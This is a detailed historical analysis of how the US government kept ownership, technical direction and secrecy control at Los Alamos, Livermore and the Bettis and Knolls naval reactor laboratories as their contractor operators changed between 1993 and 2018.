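Part 824 of its regulations also lets DOE impose civil fines for security violations. DOE's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule carrying out a presidential order, would have made Part 824 lapse after one year and Part 1045 after five, unless the department extended them. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that DOE withdrew the rule on 9 July, four days before it was due to take effect, because of public objections. An identical proposal was still pending at that point. If Part 1045 did lapse,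 Restricted Data would remain secret because the Act defines it, but DOE would lose its published procedure for deciding what the definition covers.

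## What happened when Los Alamos and Livermore changed operators?

Los Alamos changed operators in 2006 and again in 2018, and Livermore changed in 2007. Each time the government kept the site, the equipment and the power to decide what was secret, and it supervised the work more closely after the first changes. The University of California, which had run both laboratories alone since their founding, stayed on as a partner in every company that later ran them. Much the same companies joined it at both laboratories, so the two histories largely overlap.

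### Sixty years without a competition

The University of California had not meant to keep running Los Alamos. Its president, Robert Gordon Sproul, took the laboratory on in 1943 as a contribution to the war, and knew so little about the project that he once wondered in public whether it was meant to produce a death ray. In 1946 he said he would be very happy to get rid of "bomb making, plutonium, and New Mexico", but the next year he reluctantly agreed to a five-year extension. The physicist Ernest Lawrence then persuaded him and the Regents, the university's governing board, to carry on. In 1952 the university opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore, so that the two could compete for the best people and programmes.

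Pelfrey (2018), in *History's Coils*, describes the relationship of these decades as one of "mutuality". The government set the priorities and paid for the work, while the university had broad freedom in how to do it and received only a modest fixed payment. They settled differences by discussion. DOE could not dismiss anyone at the laboratories, because the staff worked for the university. Pelfrey thinks the balance of power largely favored the university, since Congress respected the laboratory directors and kept them well funded. But the government could act alone, and it appointed the first postwar director of Los Alamos without consulting the university.

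The university may not have made much use of its position. In 1970 a committee of its own faculty, led by the political scientist Paul Zinner, called the university a "benevolent absentee landlord" and its management "nominal". If the committee was right, the laboratories' directors and scientists handled much of the day-to-day direction that the government did not, and the university handled rather little.

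As the cold war ended, DOE began to tighten its oversight. James Watkins, who became Secretary of Energy in 1989, sent inspection groups known as Tiger Teams to every DOE site. A 61-member team spent five weeks at the university's unclassified laboratory in Berkeley and wrote a 700-page report, but found no serious violations. Ronald Brady, who negotiated the 1992 contracts for the university, recalled that DOE wanted to set individual scientists' tasks day by day and that the university refused. The two sides settled on a larger fee that depended on performance. The university would draft the performance standards, and DOE would have to agree to them.

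During those negotiations, David Gardner, the university's president, told Watkins that the university would not bid if DOE opened the contracts to competition, because it ran the laboratories as a public service. DOE did not open them to competition, though Pelfrey does not show that Gardner's refusal was the reason. Still, the episode looks much like the weaker failure of control, in which the state depends on an operator it cannot do without.

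### The failures of 1999 to 2004

In March 1999 Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist who wrote computer codes simulating nuclear explosions, lost his job over alleged security breaches. *The New York Times* reported that he was the prime suspect in an FBI investigation of Chinese espionage. Lee spent 278 days in prison, many of them in solitary confinement, before the case largely collapsed. He pleaded guilty to one count of downloading classified information, and the judge told him the government's actions had "embarrassed our entire nation". Pelfrey still thinks Lee probably committed the most serious security breach at the weapons laboratories in three decades.

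The case showed how badly the government and the operator had divided the work of security. The university's contract made it responsible for following DOE's security rules. But the FBI had insisted that the laboratory's director, John Browne, leave Lee in his post and tell nobody else at the university about the investigation. The university's president, Richard Atkinson, learned of the investigation only a day or so before the newspaper story. DOE's inspector general later identified nineteen people at DOE and Los Alamos who bore some responsibility. A presidential advisory board under former senator Warren Rudman criticised the laboratories for lax security, but criticised DOE most harshly.

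The department then tightened security under the existing operator. Bill Richardson, the Secretary of Energy, restricted foreign visitors and extended lie-detector tests to thousands of employees, although Atkinson feared the effect on morale and science. Richardson also demanded, in front of television cameras at a Santa Fe restaurant, that Browne fire several people, including a former director of the laboratory. Browne refused. Atkinson eventually disciplined three employees, with penalties ranging from reprimands to restrictions on their employment. Under the present Los Alamos contract, a federal official could order the removals Richardson wanted.

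In June 2000 Los Alamos reported that two computer hard drives containing classified information were missing, and two weeks later someone found them behind a copying machine. DOE proposed to take over all security responsibilities at both weapons laboratories from the university, but Congress did not support the idea.

Two years later, a reporter in Albuquerque said he had received a thirty-pound box of documents on improper purchases at Los Alamos. Atkinson sent a review team, which learned on its first day that the laboratory had just fired two employees who had contacted DOE about alleged irregularities. The team also found a backlog of more than 250 audit recommendations. Browne resigned at the end of 2002, and Atkinson replaced him with George Nanos, a retired vice admiral.

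Auditors reviewed 170,000 transactions from almost four years and found only $3,000 in fraudulent purchases, plus $320,000 in costs that DOE might not allow, in a purchasing budget of $120 million. The best-known story, that an employee tried to buy a Ford Mustang with a laboratory card, came from a car salesman's fraud against the laboratory. Linton Brooks, an under secretary at DOE, told the Regents in May 2003 that the department shared the blame. He also thought that no organisation could have done much more than the university did once the problems came out.

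By then the university had lost its protection in Congress. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, for years one of its strongest supporters, had endorsed an open competition in April, and later that year Congress required one for both laboratories. Los Alamos shut down for much of 2004 because two classified disks were mistakenly thought to be missing.

Pelfrey wrote from Berkeley, and her account is generous to the university, but the order of events does not depend on her sympathies. The government imposed stricter security in 1999, seven years before any operator changed, so it did not need a new operator to do that. It seems to have wanted a competition to bring better management, and perhaps an operator with less standing to refuse its demands.

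### The contest for Los Alamos

The competition for the Los Alamos contract nearly failed for lack of bidders. According to UC Davis' *UC retains Los Alamos reins*, Lockheed Martin, the defence company that ran Sandia, announced that it would not bid. The University of Texas and Texas A&M systems then dropped out, which seemed to leave the University of California as the only university in the contest. DOE responded by offering to raise the annual fee ninefold, to as much as $79 million, and Lockheed returned with the University of Texas as its partner. The government already had the legal right to replace the University of California, but it had to offer a much higher fee to attract other bidders.

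DOE also required any university that bid to have a partner that could manage the business side. This was awkward for the University of California, whose officials had long maintained that "one does not compete to perform a public service". When the faculty voted in 2004, three-quarters wanted the university to keep managing the weapons laboratories, but only about a quarter were willing to share the job with an industrial company. The university bid anyway, with Bechtel National, an engineering and construction firm, and two smaller partners, BWX Technologies and Washington Group International.

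The Los Angeles Times' *Power and Money in Los Alamos Contract* reported divided opinions about the two teams. Critics of the university admired Lockheed's management of Sandia and expected the old problems to continue if the university stayed. Others doubted that a weapons manufacturer should run the country's main weapons design centre, because the operator's scientists advise the government on whether it needs new bombs. A coalition of antinuclear groups announced its own bid.

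The two candidates for laboratory director, both veterans of the nuclear laboratories, were more alike than the teams that proposed them. The university and Bechtel proposed Michael Anastasio, the director of Livermore. Lockheed proposed Paul Robinson, who had just stepped down as head of Sandia and had earlier spent nearly twenty years at Los Alamos, where he led the weapons programme.

DOE chose the university's team on 21 December 2005. Samuel Bodman, the Secretary of Energy, insisted that the new contract was "not a continuation of the current contract." The new company, Los Alamos National Security, took over on 1 June 2006. *LLNL contract* (Dawson, 2007) reported that a team nearly identical to the Los Alamos winner beat one led by Northrop Grumman, another defence company, in the contest for Livermore. Lawrence Livermore National Security took over on 1 October 2007, and George Miller,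 the laboratory's director, kept his post.

### Inside the new companies

In 2007, the university's lawyer, Bill Eklund, and the head of its faculty council, John Oakley, explained the new companies to their colleagues in *An Introductory Guide to UC's Ties to LANS LLC and LLNS LLC*. They wrote that six governors held all the votes in each company. The university appointed three of them, including the chair, who could break ties on most questions. Bechtel appointed the other three, one of whom had to come from the smaller partners. A few decisions, such as how to distribute the fee, needed a unanimous vote.

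The university nominated each laboratory's director and the managers of its scientific programmes, and Bechtel nominated the deputy director. The companies nominated most business and operations managers. NNSA officials described Bechtel as the lead partner at Livermore, but the voting rules there were essentially the same as at Los Alamos, so Bechtel probably had less control than that title suggests.

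The largest change for the staff was their employer. About 18,000 University of California employees became employees of one of the two companies, and most stayed in the same offices.

The new companies had no right to withdraw from their contracts. The university's older contracts had let it withdraw on 12 months' notice, and later on 18, but its more recent ones had already dropped that right. NNSA could end the new contracts whenever it wanted, or extend them a year at a time, from seven years to a maximum of twenty, if the operator performed well.

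The membership could change without any competition. Another engineering company, URS, was already buying Washington Group when Eklund and Oakley wrote. The fourth member at Livermore is now Amentum, a government contractor.

### What the change cost

The most careful study of the first two handovers is the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013). Its committee visited Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, met dozens of scientists and engineers at all levels, questioned their directors and senior NNSA managers, and read the contracts. Sandia was a useful comparison because it had kept the same operator since 1993.

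Under the university alone, the annual fee for each laboratory had been less than $10 million. It rose to about $60 million at Los Alamos and $40 million at Livermore, while Sandia's stayed at about $25 million. NNSA told the committee that it had raised the fees to attract industrial bidders. The private company at Los Alamos also had to pay a New Mexico tax from which the university had been exempt, and the government had to put $30 million into the pension funds at each laboratory.

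The committee estimated the total effect on the laboratories' budgets at roughly $100 million a year. This seems to be the figure for each laboratory, since the committee's estimate for Livermore alone was $70 million and the laboratory's director put it at $130 million. Most of the money went on things other than the fee. The increase in Livermore's fee, about $35 million, was only about 3 percent of DOE's science and engineering funding for the laboratory. NNSA's office at Livermore told the committee that the government was saving a good deal on its contributions to the university's pension system. The laboratory did not receive these savings and had to cover the added costs within its own budget.

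Livermore reduced its staff after the handover. The committee found that the cuts hurt the people there, as did the abrupt change in their pensions and health care. Apart from the cuts, it found no increase in turnover among scientists and engineers. A senior scientist at Los Alamos put the rate at about 4 percent a year, and a senior manager at Livermore thought it had peaked at about 5 percent. These are two insiders' estimates from years when jobs elsewhere were scarce, so more people may have wanted to leave. Still, they suggest that a laboratory can change operators without a mass departure of staff. Recruitment also held up, with some strain. The manager who hired computing specialists for Livermore said that about 80 percent of those offered a job still accepted, compared with 98 percent in the past.

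Many scientists believed that the larger fees would distort decisions about research. The committee asked repeatedly for examples and received none. It did find a poor relationship between the laboratories and NNSA, which it described as "becoming dysfunctional". The agency trusted the laboratories less and less and was checking their work in increasing detail. Staff needed approval to work at home, take a computer off the site or buy office supplies, although NNSA described its approach as "eyes on and hands off". Staff told the committee that NNSA had once treated the laboratories as partners but now gave them tasks and treated them as ordinary contractors.

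The same complaints came from Sandia, where the operator had not changed. Partly for that reason, the committee concluded that the new contracts had not caused the most serious problems. This evidence is rough, since it rests on one comparison laboratory and largely on what people chose to tell the visitors. But all three laboratories had the same federal overseer, which explains a shared problem more easily than a change of operator at two of them does.

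### How Los Alamos National Security lost the contract

The first new operator of Los Alamos started fairly well. For the 2008 fiscal year, NNSA awarded it a fixed fee of about $22 million, $41.5 million of a possible $51.3 million in performance fee, and one extra year on the contract (NNSA 2008).

The extra years mattered because the company could lose the chance to earn them. *Four Strikes and You're Out*, by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, quotes the clause, which would permanently end the extensions after four failures to earn a year. The group reports that the company missed the standard in 2012 but received the year through a waiver. It missed again in 2013, and NNSA did not waive the result.

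In February 2014 a drum of plutonium waste from Los Alamos burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, DOE's underground waste store in south-eastern New Mexico. The laboratory had packed the drum badly, and organic material in it reacted with nitrate salts. The accident contaminated several workers and closed the store for years. Shortcomings in NNSA's own processes contributed to the accident, as did those of the operators.

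NNSA cut the company's fee for the year by 90 percent, to $6.25 million out of a possible $63.4 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015) reports that the government classed the accident as a "first-degree performance failure", the most serious kind. NNSA gave the company no extra year on its contract and took back one it had earned earlier. Laboratory director Charles McMillan told his staff that the drum was the main reason for that year's "unsatisfactory" rating in operations, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *LANL Performance Takes Hit From WIPP Incident*.

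The 2015 evaluation was much better, but it still ended the company's hopes of extending its contract. *LANL Contract Goes Out For Bid After 2017* (Clark, 2015) reproduces in full McMillan's memo to the staff, which lists ratings of "excellent" for science and "very good" for nuclear weapons work. To earn another year, the laboratory needed more than "satisfactory" in all six categories. It fell short in operations and infrastructure, where it scored 49 points and needed 51, according to Physics Today's *What went wrong with the Los Alamos contract* (2016). An accident at an electrical substation in May had injured nine workers, one of them critically.

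The company lost the contract because of both the failed evaluations and the drum accident. It had missed the standard in 2013, 2014 and 2015, and the year that NNSA took back counted as a fourth failure. The drum accident caused two of the four. Without it, the company might well have kept the contract longer, but its safety record would still have been poor.

Livermore did well in the same period under a nearly identical contract and set of partners. NNSA's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC, DE-AC52-07NA27344, Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Fee* records that the operator received 91 percent of the available fee for nuclear weapons work that year. A former Los Alamos official told Physics Today that the difference was cultural: Los Alamos had valued basic science above all since Oppenheimer's time, whereas Livermore had always organised itself around projects. That is one person's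 opinion, but the operators were so similar that they don't easily explain the contrast.

It also helps explain why Bechtel disappointed the people who had brought it in. Tyler Przybylek, the main author of the Los Alamos contract, had expected the company to install better finance and purchasing systems, and said it never did. Robert Kuckuck, the last director while the university ran the laboratory alone, thought industry had not sent its best people and that none of those it sent saw a career there. The former official added that the scientists soon realised "they could wait all these industry guys out".

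Przybylek also blamed the fee for some of the friction with Washington. He said that once NNSA was paying so much, it felt it had to justify the expense and began to manage the details. This explanation fits what the National Research Council's committee saw at Los Alamos and Livermore, but fits less well at Sandia, where the fee had hardly changed and the complaints were much the same.

### A new operator at Los Alamos, the old one at Livermore

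NNSA gave the company a final year, to September 2018, and explained why to Schneidmiller (2016), in *Los Alamos National Laboratory M&O Contract Extended 1 Year*. The agency needed time to prepare a competition and to hand over the clean-up of old waste, which DOE had decided to take away from the laboratory's operator. NNSA was also choosing an operator for Sandia, and Physics Today's *Los Alamos contract extended for another year* points out that the agency would have struggled to run both competitions at once. The company had failed its evaluations but stayed on because the government was not ready to replace it, and it left twelve years after taking over.

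The partners split up for the new contest. Bechtel bid with Purdue University, and BWX Technologies was believed to have joined the engineering firm Jacobs, according to Physics Today's *UC hangs on to the Los Alamos contract* (2018). The University of California joined Texas A&M and Battelle, a nonprofit research organisation that helped manage five other national laboratories. Their company, Triad, won the contract in June 2018 and took over on 1 November. None of the three losing teams protested, Leone reported in *Triad Appears to Lock Up Los Alamos Contract, With No Protests Filed*.

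All three members of Triad are nonprofits. In Defense Daily's *Returning Nuke Weapons Lab to Non-Profit Structure Key in Big Contract Win*, a University of California executive said that removing the profit-seeking mindset was central to the bid. Triad's maximum fee for its first year was about a third lower than its predecessor's for 2014. The government had in effect given up on part of the model it had introduced twelve years earlier.

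NNSA also gave up some leverage by granting Triad all five of its optional years at once, which extended the contract to October 2028. The previous operator had to earn its extra years one at a time. In its announcement, NNSA (2022) cited price, past performance and, "most importantly", the need for continuity. The agency still grades Triad and cuts its fee for poor work, but until 2028 it cannot threaten to let the contract expire.

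NNSA extended the Livermore contract to 2031 without holding a competition. Its *Justification for Other than Full and Open Competition LLNL MO Contract Extension* (2024) values the extension at an estimated $26.2 billion, including an optional further year. The agency argued that a new operator would probably raise costs and add risk to the work, and it expected no meaningful improvement from a competition.

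That may be correct, especially given what the first competitions cost. But the same argument would apply to any operator that does an adequate job, and it gets stronger the longer the operator stays. NNSA's *System of Management and Operating Contracts* provisionally schedules the next Livermore competition for fiscal year 2032 and the next Los Alamos competition for 2038, ten years after Triad's contract ends. The agency has not decided whether to extend Triad's contract for that long, and the Secretary of Energy would have to approve the extension.

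### Scoring the three handovers

| Handover | Ownership | Direction | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 2006: University of California to Los Alamos National Security | Stayed with the government | Government's hold tightened | Stayed with the government |
| Livermore, 2007: University of California to Lawrence Livermore National Security | Stayed with the government | Government's hold tightened | Stayed with the government |
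| Los Alamos, 2018: Los Alamos National Security to Triad | Stayed with the government | Stayed with the government, which also gave the clean-up work to another contractor | Stayed with the government |

Ownership is the easy column. No operator acquired a building or a machine at any of the three handovers, and none claimed to.

The handovers did not change secrecy law or DOE's power to apply it. The scandals of 1999 to 2004 did not challenge that power, because they were failures to protect secrets and no operator involved claimed the right to decide what was secret.

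It is harder to judge how much the government directs the work, though it has more formal power over it than in the university's first decades. The government now writes the criteria for each year's evaluation, whereas in 1992 the university still drafted the standards by which DOE would judge it. Both operators received their latest grades in December 2025, in NNSA's *Triad National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) and *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025).

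The handovers only partly explain DOE's tighter control of the laboratories. DOE had been tightening its supervision since about 1989, and a task force complained in 1995 that the laboratories had become virtually government-operated. The competitions strengthened DOE's control by adding a large fee that it could withhold. They also showed that a university that had once refused to compete would now do so.

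Greater power over the operator did not always give the government more control over the laboratory. NNSA could take $57 million from a company within a year of an accident, but both the agency and Bechtel found it harder to change how people at Los Alamos packed waste or planned dangerous work. The government had firm control over programmes and budgets, but much less over how staff did their work.

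### The university never left

The University of California has been part of every operator that either laboratory has had, so the government may have kept control through three handovers only because the handovers changed so little. Jay Coghlan, the director of Nuclear Watch New Mexico, criticized the university's continued role in 2016, calling it "the common thread" in decades of mismanagement at Los Alamos.

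The facts mostly support the objection. In 2006 and 2007 the university kept half the votes in each company, along with the casting vote and the right to nominate the director. The staff had previously worked for the university. Anastasio came to Los Alamos from a laboratory that the university ran, and Miller stayed at Livermore. The university still supplies the chair of the Livermore board, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC* (2026).

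Still, the university's role shrank from sole operator of Los Alamos to one of two main partners, and then to one of three members of Triad. It no longer employed the staff, and it had to accept partners that most of its faculty did not want. In 2018 it probably lost the choice of director as well, since Thomas Mason, who runs Los Alamos for Triad, came from Battelle. Bechtel, which had held half the votes on the Los Alamos board, left. None of these changes weakened the government's ownership or legal powers.

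The government had a real choice in 2005, even though it chose the incumbent university. The other bidder, Lockheed, was the country's largest defence contractor and already ran a nuclear weapons laboratory, and many people in Washington thought the university should not be rewarded for its failures. If Lockheed had won, the government would still have owned the site, and the classification rules and NNSA's contractual powers would have been the same.

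The government has never had to find out whether Los Alamos or Livermore would work as well without the university. Officials may have kept choosing teams that included the university because those teams were the best, or because they were afraid to do without it. Either reason would have led to the same awards. Sandia offers a little evidence, since AT&T left it completely in 1993, but that handover was also partial because the company that employed Sandia's staff only changed owners. The naval reactor laboratories are a better test because entire operators left them.

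## What happened when the naval reactor laboratories changed operators?

General Electric, Westinghouse, Lockheed Martin and Bechtel have each run at least one of the two naval reactor laboratories, but none of them helps run either today. Each time a company left, the government kept the site, the secrets and the direction of the work. Fluor Marine Propulsion, a special-purpose company owned by the engineering firm Fluor, now runs both laboratories.

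### What the laboratories do

The Bettis Atomic Power Laboratory, near Pittsburgh, and the Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory, near Schenectady, New York, design the reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers. According to NNSA's *Naval Nuclear Laboratory*, Bettis supports the Nimitz-class carriers and Seawolf-class attack submarines, and leads the design of the reactor plant for the newer Ford-class carriers. Knolls is the lead laboratory for the Virginia-class attack submarines and the Columbia class, the next ballistic missile submarines.

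After a ship enters service, the laboratories give the fleet technical support. They also train the sailors who operate the reactors, partly on land-based reactors at the Kesselring Site in West Milton, New York. One contract covers Bettis, Knolls, Kesselring and the Naval Reactors Facility in Idaho. Since 2016 the government has called the four sites collectively the Naval Nuclear Laboratory.

### The sequence of operators

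| Laboratory | Operator | Parent company | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bettis | Westinghouse | None | 1949 to 1999 |
| Bettis | Bechtel Bettis, Inc. | Bechtel | 1999 to January 2009 |
| Knolls | General Electric | None | 1946 to 1993 |
| Knolls | KAPL, Inc. | Martin Marietta, then Lockheed Martin from 1995 | 1993 to January 2009 |
| Both | Bechtel Marine Propulsion Corporation | Bechtel | February 2009 to September 2018 |
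| Both | Fluor Marine Propulsion, LLC | Fluor | Since October 2018 |

These dates come from the *Environmental Summary Report for the Bettis Atomic Power Laboratory* (2022) and the *Knolls Laboratory Environmental Summary Report* (2022), two histories that the present operator, Fluor Marine Propulsion, wrote for DOE.

Two of the changes were fairly minor. In 1995 Martin Marietta merged with Lockheed, so KAPL, Inc. had a new owner but continued to run Knolls. In 2009 Bettis passed from one Bechtel company to another. In the other five changes, a parent company left a laboratory for good: Knolls in 1993, 2009 and 2018, and Bettis in 1999 and 2018.

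The departures of the 1990s probably owed more to the companies' own plans than to any decision in Washington. General Electric sold its aerospace business to Martin Marietta in 1993, and by 1999 Westinghouse had become the broadcaster CBS. Bechtel (1999) announced that it was buying two industrial divisions from CBS, a few months after taking over the contracts for Bettis. It valued those contracts at $4.5 billion and put the laboratory's staff at more than 2,900. CBS could sell the divisions because it owned them, but it did not own Bettis. Bechtel said it had taken on the laboratory's contracts from DOE and the Navy.

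The later changes followed open competitions. In 2008 the government merged the Bettis and Knolls contracts into one and invited bids. Bechtel kept Bettis and won Knolls from Lockheed Martin in a pair of five-year contracts that Bechtel (2008) valued at $6 billion. The two laboratories were still to work with "complete technical independence", according to NNSA's *Bechtel Marine Propulsion Selected to Manage Bettis and Knolls (KAPL) Atomic Power* (2008), so the Navy kept two separate groups of reactor designers even though one company employed both.

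### Who owned the land at Bettis

Westinghouse owned the Bettis site before the government did. It bought the site, Pittsburgh's first airfield, in early 1949 and added neighbouring land in 1952. (The Naval Nuclear Laboratory's web page *Bettis Atomic Power Laboratory* dates the purchase to 1948.) Westinghouse acquired the land under a contract with the Atomic Energy Commission that gave the commission an option to buy it. The commission exercised the option in 1957, and the government has held title ever since.

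For about eight years, the operator owned the site where it designed the Navy's reactors. If Westinghouse had still owned the site when it left in 1999, the government would have had to buy it, rent it or move the work elsewhere, and Westinghouse could have asked a high price. The government avoided this through the option agreed at the start.

DOE has acquired more property for the site in its own name under later operators. It added 5.7 acres in 2002 and a former car-repair property in 2008. In 2020, when Fluor was running the laboratory, DOE acquired a house and a former bar and restaurant next door.

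### The handover of 2018

Bechtel's contracts were due to end on 30 September 2018. Defense Daily's *DoE, Navy, Seek Bids for Naval Nuclear Lab Manager* reported that DOE and the Navy asked for bids on 2 January. DOE received Fluor's proposal on 5 March. DOE and the Navy chose Fluor on 12 July, and it took over on 1 October. Leone (2018) reported in *Fluor Taking Over Naval Nuclear Laboratory Oct. 1, Under Big New Contracts* that the Navy had received two offers. A Bechtel spokesperson confirmed that the company had bid to stay.

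The naval laboratories are a clearer test of state control than Los Alamos or Livermore, where the University of California has been part of every operator. Bechtel had run Bettis for almost twenty years and Knolls for nearly ten, and it wanted to keep both. Its experience and connections did not force the government to keep it on, and it had no place in the company that replaced it.

Fluor holds one contract with DOE and another with the Navy. The DOE contract has an initial five-year term and an option for five more years, with an estimated cost of $8.5 billion for each period. The Navy contract could be worth about $13 billion, bringing the total to about $30 billion over ten years if the government exercised every option. DOE has since exercised its option, extending its contract through 2028, according to Defense and Munitions' *Naval Nuclear Laboratory*. The Navy contract's potential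 value has risen by 47 percent to $19.2 billion, according to HigherGov, a website that compiles federal contract data. That increase alone would raise the combined total to about $36 billion.

DOE expected the three-month transition to cost $250,000 under its contract with Fluor. It paid Triad $12.4 million for the transition at Los Alamos in the same year. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since Fluor may have absorbed some costs or charged them to the Navy.

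Fluor's fee is also low, at half of what the formula in its DOE contract would otherwise give, apparently because Fluor offered that discount in its bid. By contrast, DOE had needed a much higher fee to attract bidders to Los Alamos in 2005.

Other terms of the DOE contract, which NNSA publishes, resemble Triad's. They include a guarantee from the parent company and forbid replacing Fluor Marine Propulsion with another company without the contracting officer's written approval. The contract names Tom D'Agostino, then president of Fluor's government business, as the official accountable for performance. D'Agostino headed NNSA when it chose Bechtel in 2008. The government may be able to change companies, but few people know how to run such a laboratory.

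### What happened to the staff

In the 2008 competition, the government required the winner to hire the entire workforce at its current pay and benefits, and NNSA promised no job cuts. This was a much gentler change than the one at Livermore a year earlier. Bechtel offered engineers at Knolls jobs at the same salary, so they had little reason to refuse.

NAVSEA, the Navy command that buys and maintains ships, announced the new operator in *Naval Reactors awards Naval Nuclear Laboratory contracts to Fluor Marine Propulsion, LLC* (2018). The announcement described the three-month transition as a way to give the workforce stability and keep vital work going. It did not repeat the promise on pay, though the contract has its own rules for moving existing employees and their pensions to the new company.

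The government deliberately kept the workforce when it changed operators. The change therefore shows that the government could replace the company at the top, along with that company's managers and methods, but not that the Navy could manage without the engineers who worked under them.

### One office in two departments

Naval Reactors, the federal office in charge of the laboratories, belongs to both DOE and the Navy, and one person heads both parts. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the programme from its early days until 1982. When Rickover retired, President Reagan issued Executive Order 12344 (Reagan Library, 1982). Its stated purpose was to preserve the structure and practices the programme had developed.

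The director may be a civilian or a naval officer, but must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The appointment needs the President's approval and lasts eight years, longer than most presidents stay in office. The Secretaries of Energy and the Navy can shorten or extend the term only if both agree.

Within DOE, the director has "direct supervision" over Bettis and Knolls. The director is responsible for the reactors from research and design through construction, refuelling and repair to disposal, and sets and enforces the safety standards. On the Navy side, the director supervises all technical work on nuclear propulsion, helps to choose the people who operate the reactors, and reports directly to the Chief of Naval Operations, the service's most senior officer. When NNSA began work in 2000, the director also became one of its deputy administrators, but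 kept the powers given by the order.

A president can usually cancel an executive order by signing another, but in 1984 Congress passed a law keeping this order in force "until changed by law". Justia's *2012 US Code* (2012) sets out this history. In December 2025, Congress moved the provision to a different part of the federal code but kept the wording, which Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) reproduces. A president who wanted to break up Naval Reactors would therefore presumably need an act of Congress.

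### Why the direction is tighter than at the weapons laboratories

NNSA supervises Los Alamos and Livermore closely, but the operators' staff still provide much of the technical judgement there, including advice on whether the weapons are safe and reliable. In the naval programme, a federal official makes the final technical judgement.

If engineers at Knolls want to change the cooling system of a submarine reactor, they can do the calculations and recommend the change. Naval Reactors decides whether it goes into the specification, how the shipyard must build and inspect it, and what procedures the crew will follow. If the system fails at sea years later, the same office has to deal with it. A new company at Knolls would inherit the engineers and the drawings, but the government would keep the authority to approve the design.

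Fluor Marine Propulsion's history of Bettis says that all work there has always been under the "sole technical direction" of the federal programme. Fluor would be unlikely to say otherwise about its customer, but the executive order provides a legal basis for the claim. The programme also keeps its own representatives at the laboratories, and its headquarters staff carry out inspections.

The government also changed the purpose of Knolls while keeping General Electric as its operator. Knolls began as a general laboratory for the Atomic Energy Commission, where General Electric worked on separating materials from used nuclear fuel and on a reactor for a power station. In 1950 the reactor project became a naval one, and by the late 1950s Knolls was turning from reactors cooled by liquid sodium to the pressurised-water type that the Navy preferred.

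A later dispute shows that an operator can be left to defend how it carries out a government order. In 1996 the operator of Knolls, then part of Lockheed Martin, laid off 31 people. Proskauer's *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Lab* explains that the federal government had ordered it to reduce its workforce, and that all but one of the 31 were aged 40 or over. The company chose whom to dismiss by scoring employees on performance, flexibility and how critical their skills were, with extra points for length of service. Twenty-eight of those dismissed sued it for age discrimination, and the company had to defend its choices in court for more than a decade. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that an employer in such a case must prove that it relied on reasonable factors other than age.

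The government seems to rely less on money to steer the naval laboratories. Part of Triad's fee depends on a yearly evaluation. Fluor's does not, although its contract does apply DOE's standard clause on withholding fees. The office overseeing the naval laboratories approves the designs itself, so it has less need to pay a bonus for good ones.

Naval Reactors' authority also extends to work at other laboratories. For example, the contract under which Triad operates Los Alamos bars Triad from claiming copyright in data that Naval Reactors paid for.

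### Ownership, direction and secrecy

All five departures had the same result on all three measures, but they are not equally good evidence. General Electric and Westinghouse seem to have left because their businesses were changing, so their departures in 1993 and 1999 show mainly that a company could not take a laboratory with it. In 2009 and 2018, by contrast, the government chose a new company over the one already running the laboratory.

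The government owned both laboratories before the first of these departures and kept ownership through all of them. Only Bettis had ever been privately owned, in its early years, and that ended more than forty years before Westinghouse left.

Naval Reactors continued to direct the laboratories after the operators changed. Unlike at Los Alamos and Livermore, the handovers did not bring tighter government control, probably because there was little room to tighten it further.

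The government also kept control of information about the programme, including some that is not classified. Restricted Data law covers reactor secrets as well as weapons secrets. Fluor's contract also has a clause protecting unclassified naval propulsion information and another on releasing information to the public. The executive order makes the director of Naval Reactors responsible for both security and public information for the programme. An operator might therefore need the government's permission to publish even a harmless-looking paper on pumps.

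None of these companies refused to leave, and the government has not had to remove a naval operator against serious resistance. It has also had few candidates to choose from. It received two offers in 2018, which was enough for a competition, but if Bechtel had been the only bidder, the government's right to replace it would have been much less useful.

The DOE contract with Fluor ends on 30 September 2028, and neither DOE nor the Navy appears to have announced the next competition. If they follow the 2018 timetable, they will ask for bids around January 2028. In October 2026 the Navy added $2.41 billion to its own contract with Fluor, with 47 percent of the work in Pittsburgh, 45 percent in Schenectady and the rest in Idaho Falls, according to *Fluor subsidiary nabs $2.4B Navy nuclear contract* (Obando, 2026).

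## When did secrecy at the laboratories loosen, and who loosened it?

Secrecy loosened most on 7 December 1993, when Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's Secretary of Energy, released most of Livermore's research on laser fusion along with many other nuclear secrets. Congress and a later secretary tightened the rules from 1998, and Los Alamos withdrew thousands of unclassified reports from public access after the attacks of September 2001. The University of California ran both laboratories throughout this period, and neither passed to a new operator until 2006.

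| Date | Event | Who decided | Operator | What outsiders could read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 to 1990 | Partial releases of laser-fusion research | Atomic Energy Commission and its successors | University of California | Some designs and calculations became open |
| December 1993 | O'Leary's openness programme | Secretary of Energy | University of California | Most laser-fusion research became open |
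| 1998 to 1999 | Tighter security and slower declassification | Congress and the Secretary of Energy | University of California | New releases slowed, but O'Leary's stayed open |
| 2001 to 2002 | Withdrawal of Los Alamos reports | Los Alamos, while it waited for NNSA | University of California | Thousands of unclassified reports went offline |
| 2006 and 2007 | Handovers at Los Alamos and Livermore | DOE | Two new companies | No change in the secrecy rules |
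| 2018 | Handover at Los Alamos | DOE | Triad | No change in the secrecy rules |

The dates show that secrecy can change a great deal while the operator stays the same. They are weaker evidence that a new operator makes no difference, because the evidence covers only three handovers and secrecy depends on more than the rules. A cautious new operator might discourage its scientists from publishing work that the rules allow. Comparing how many open papers each laboratory published before and after its handover would be a better test.

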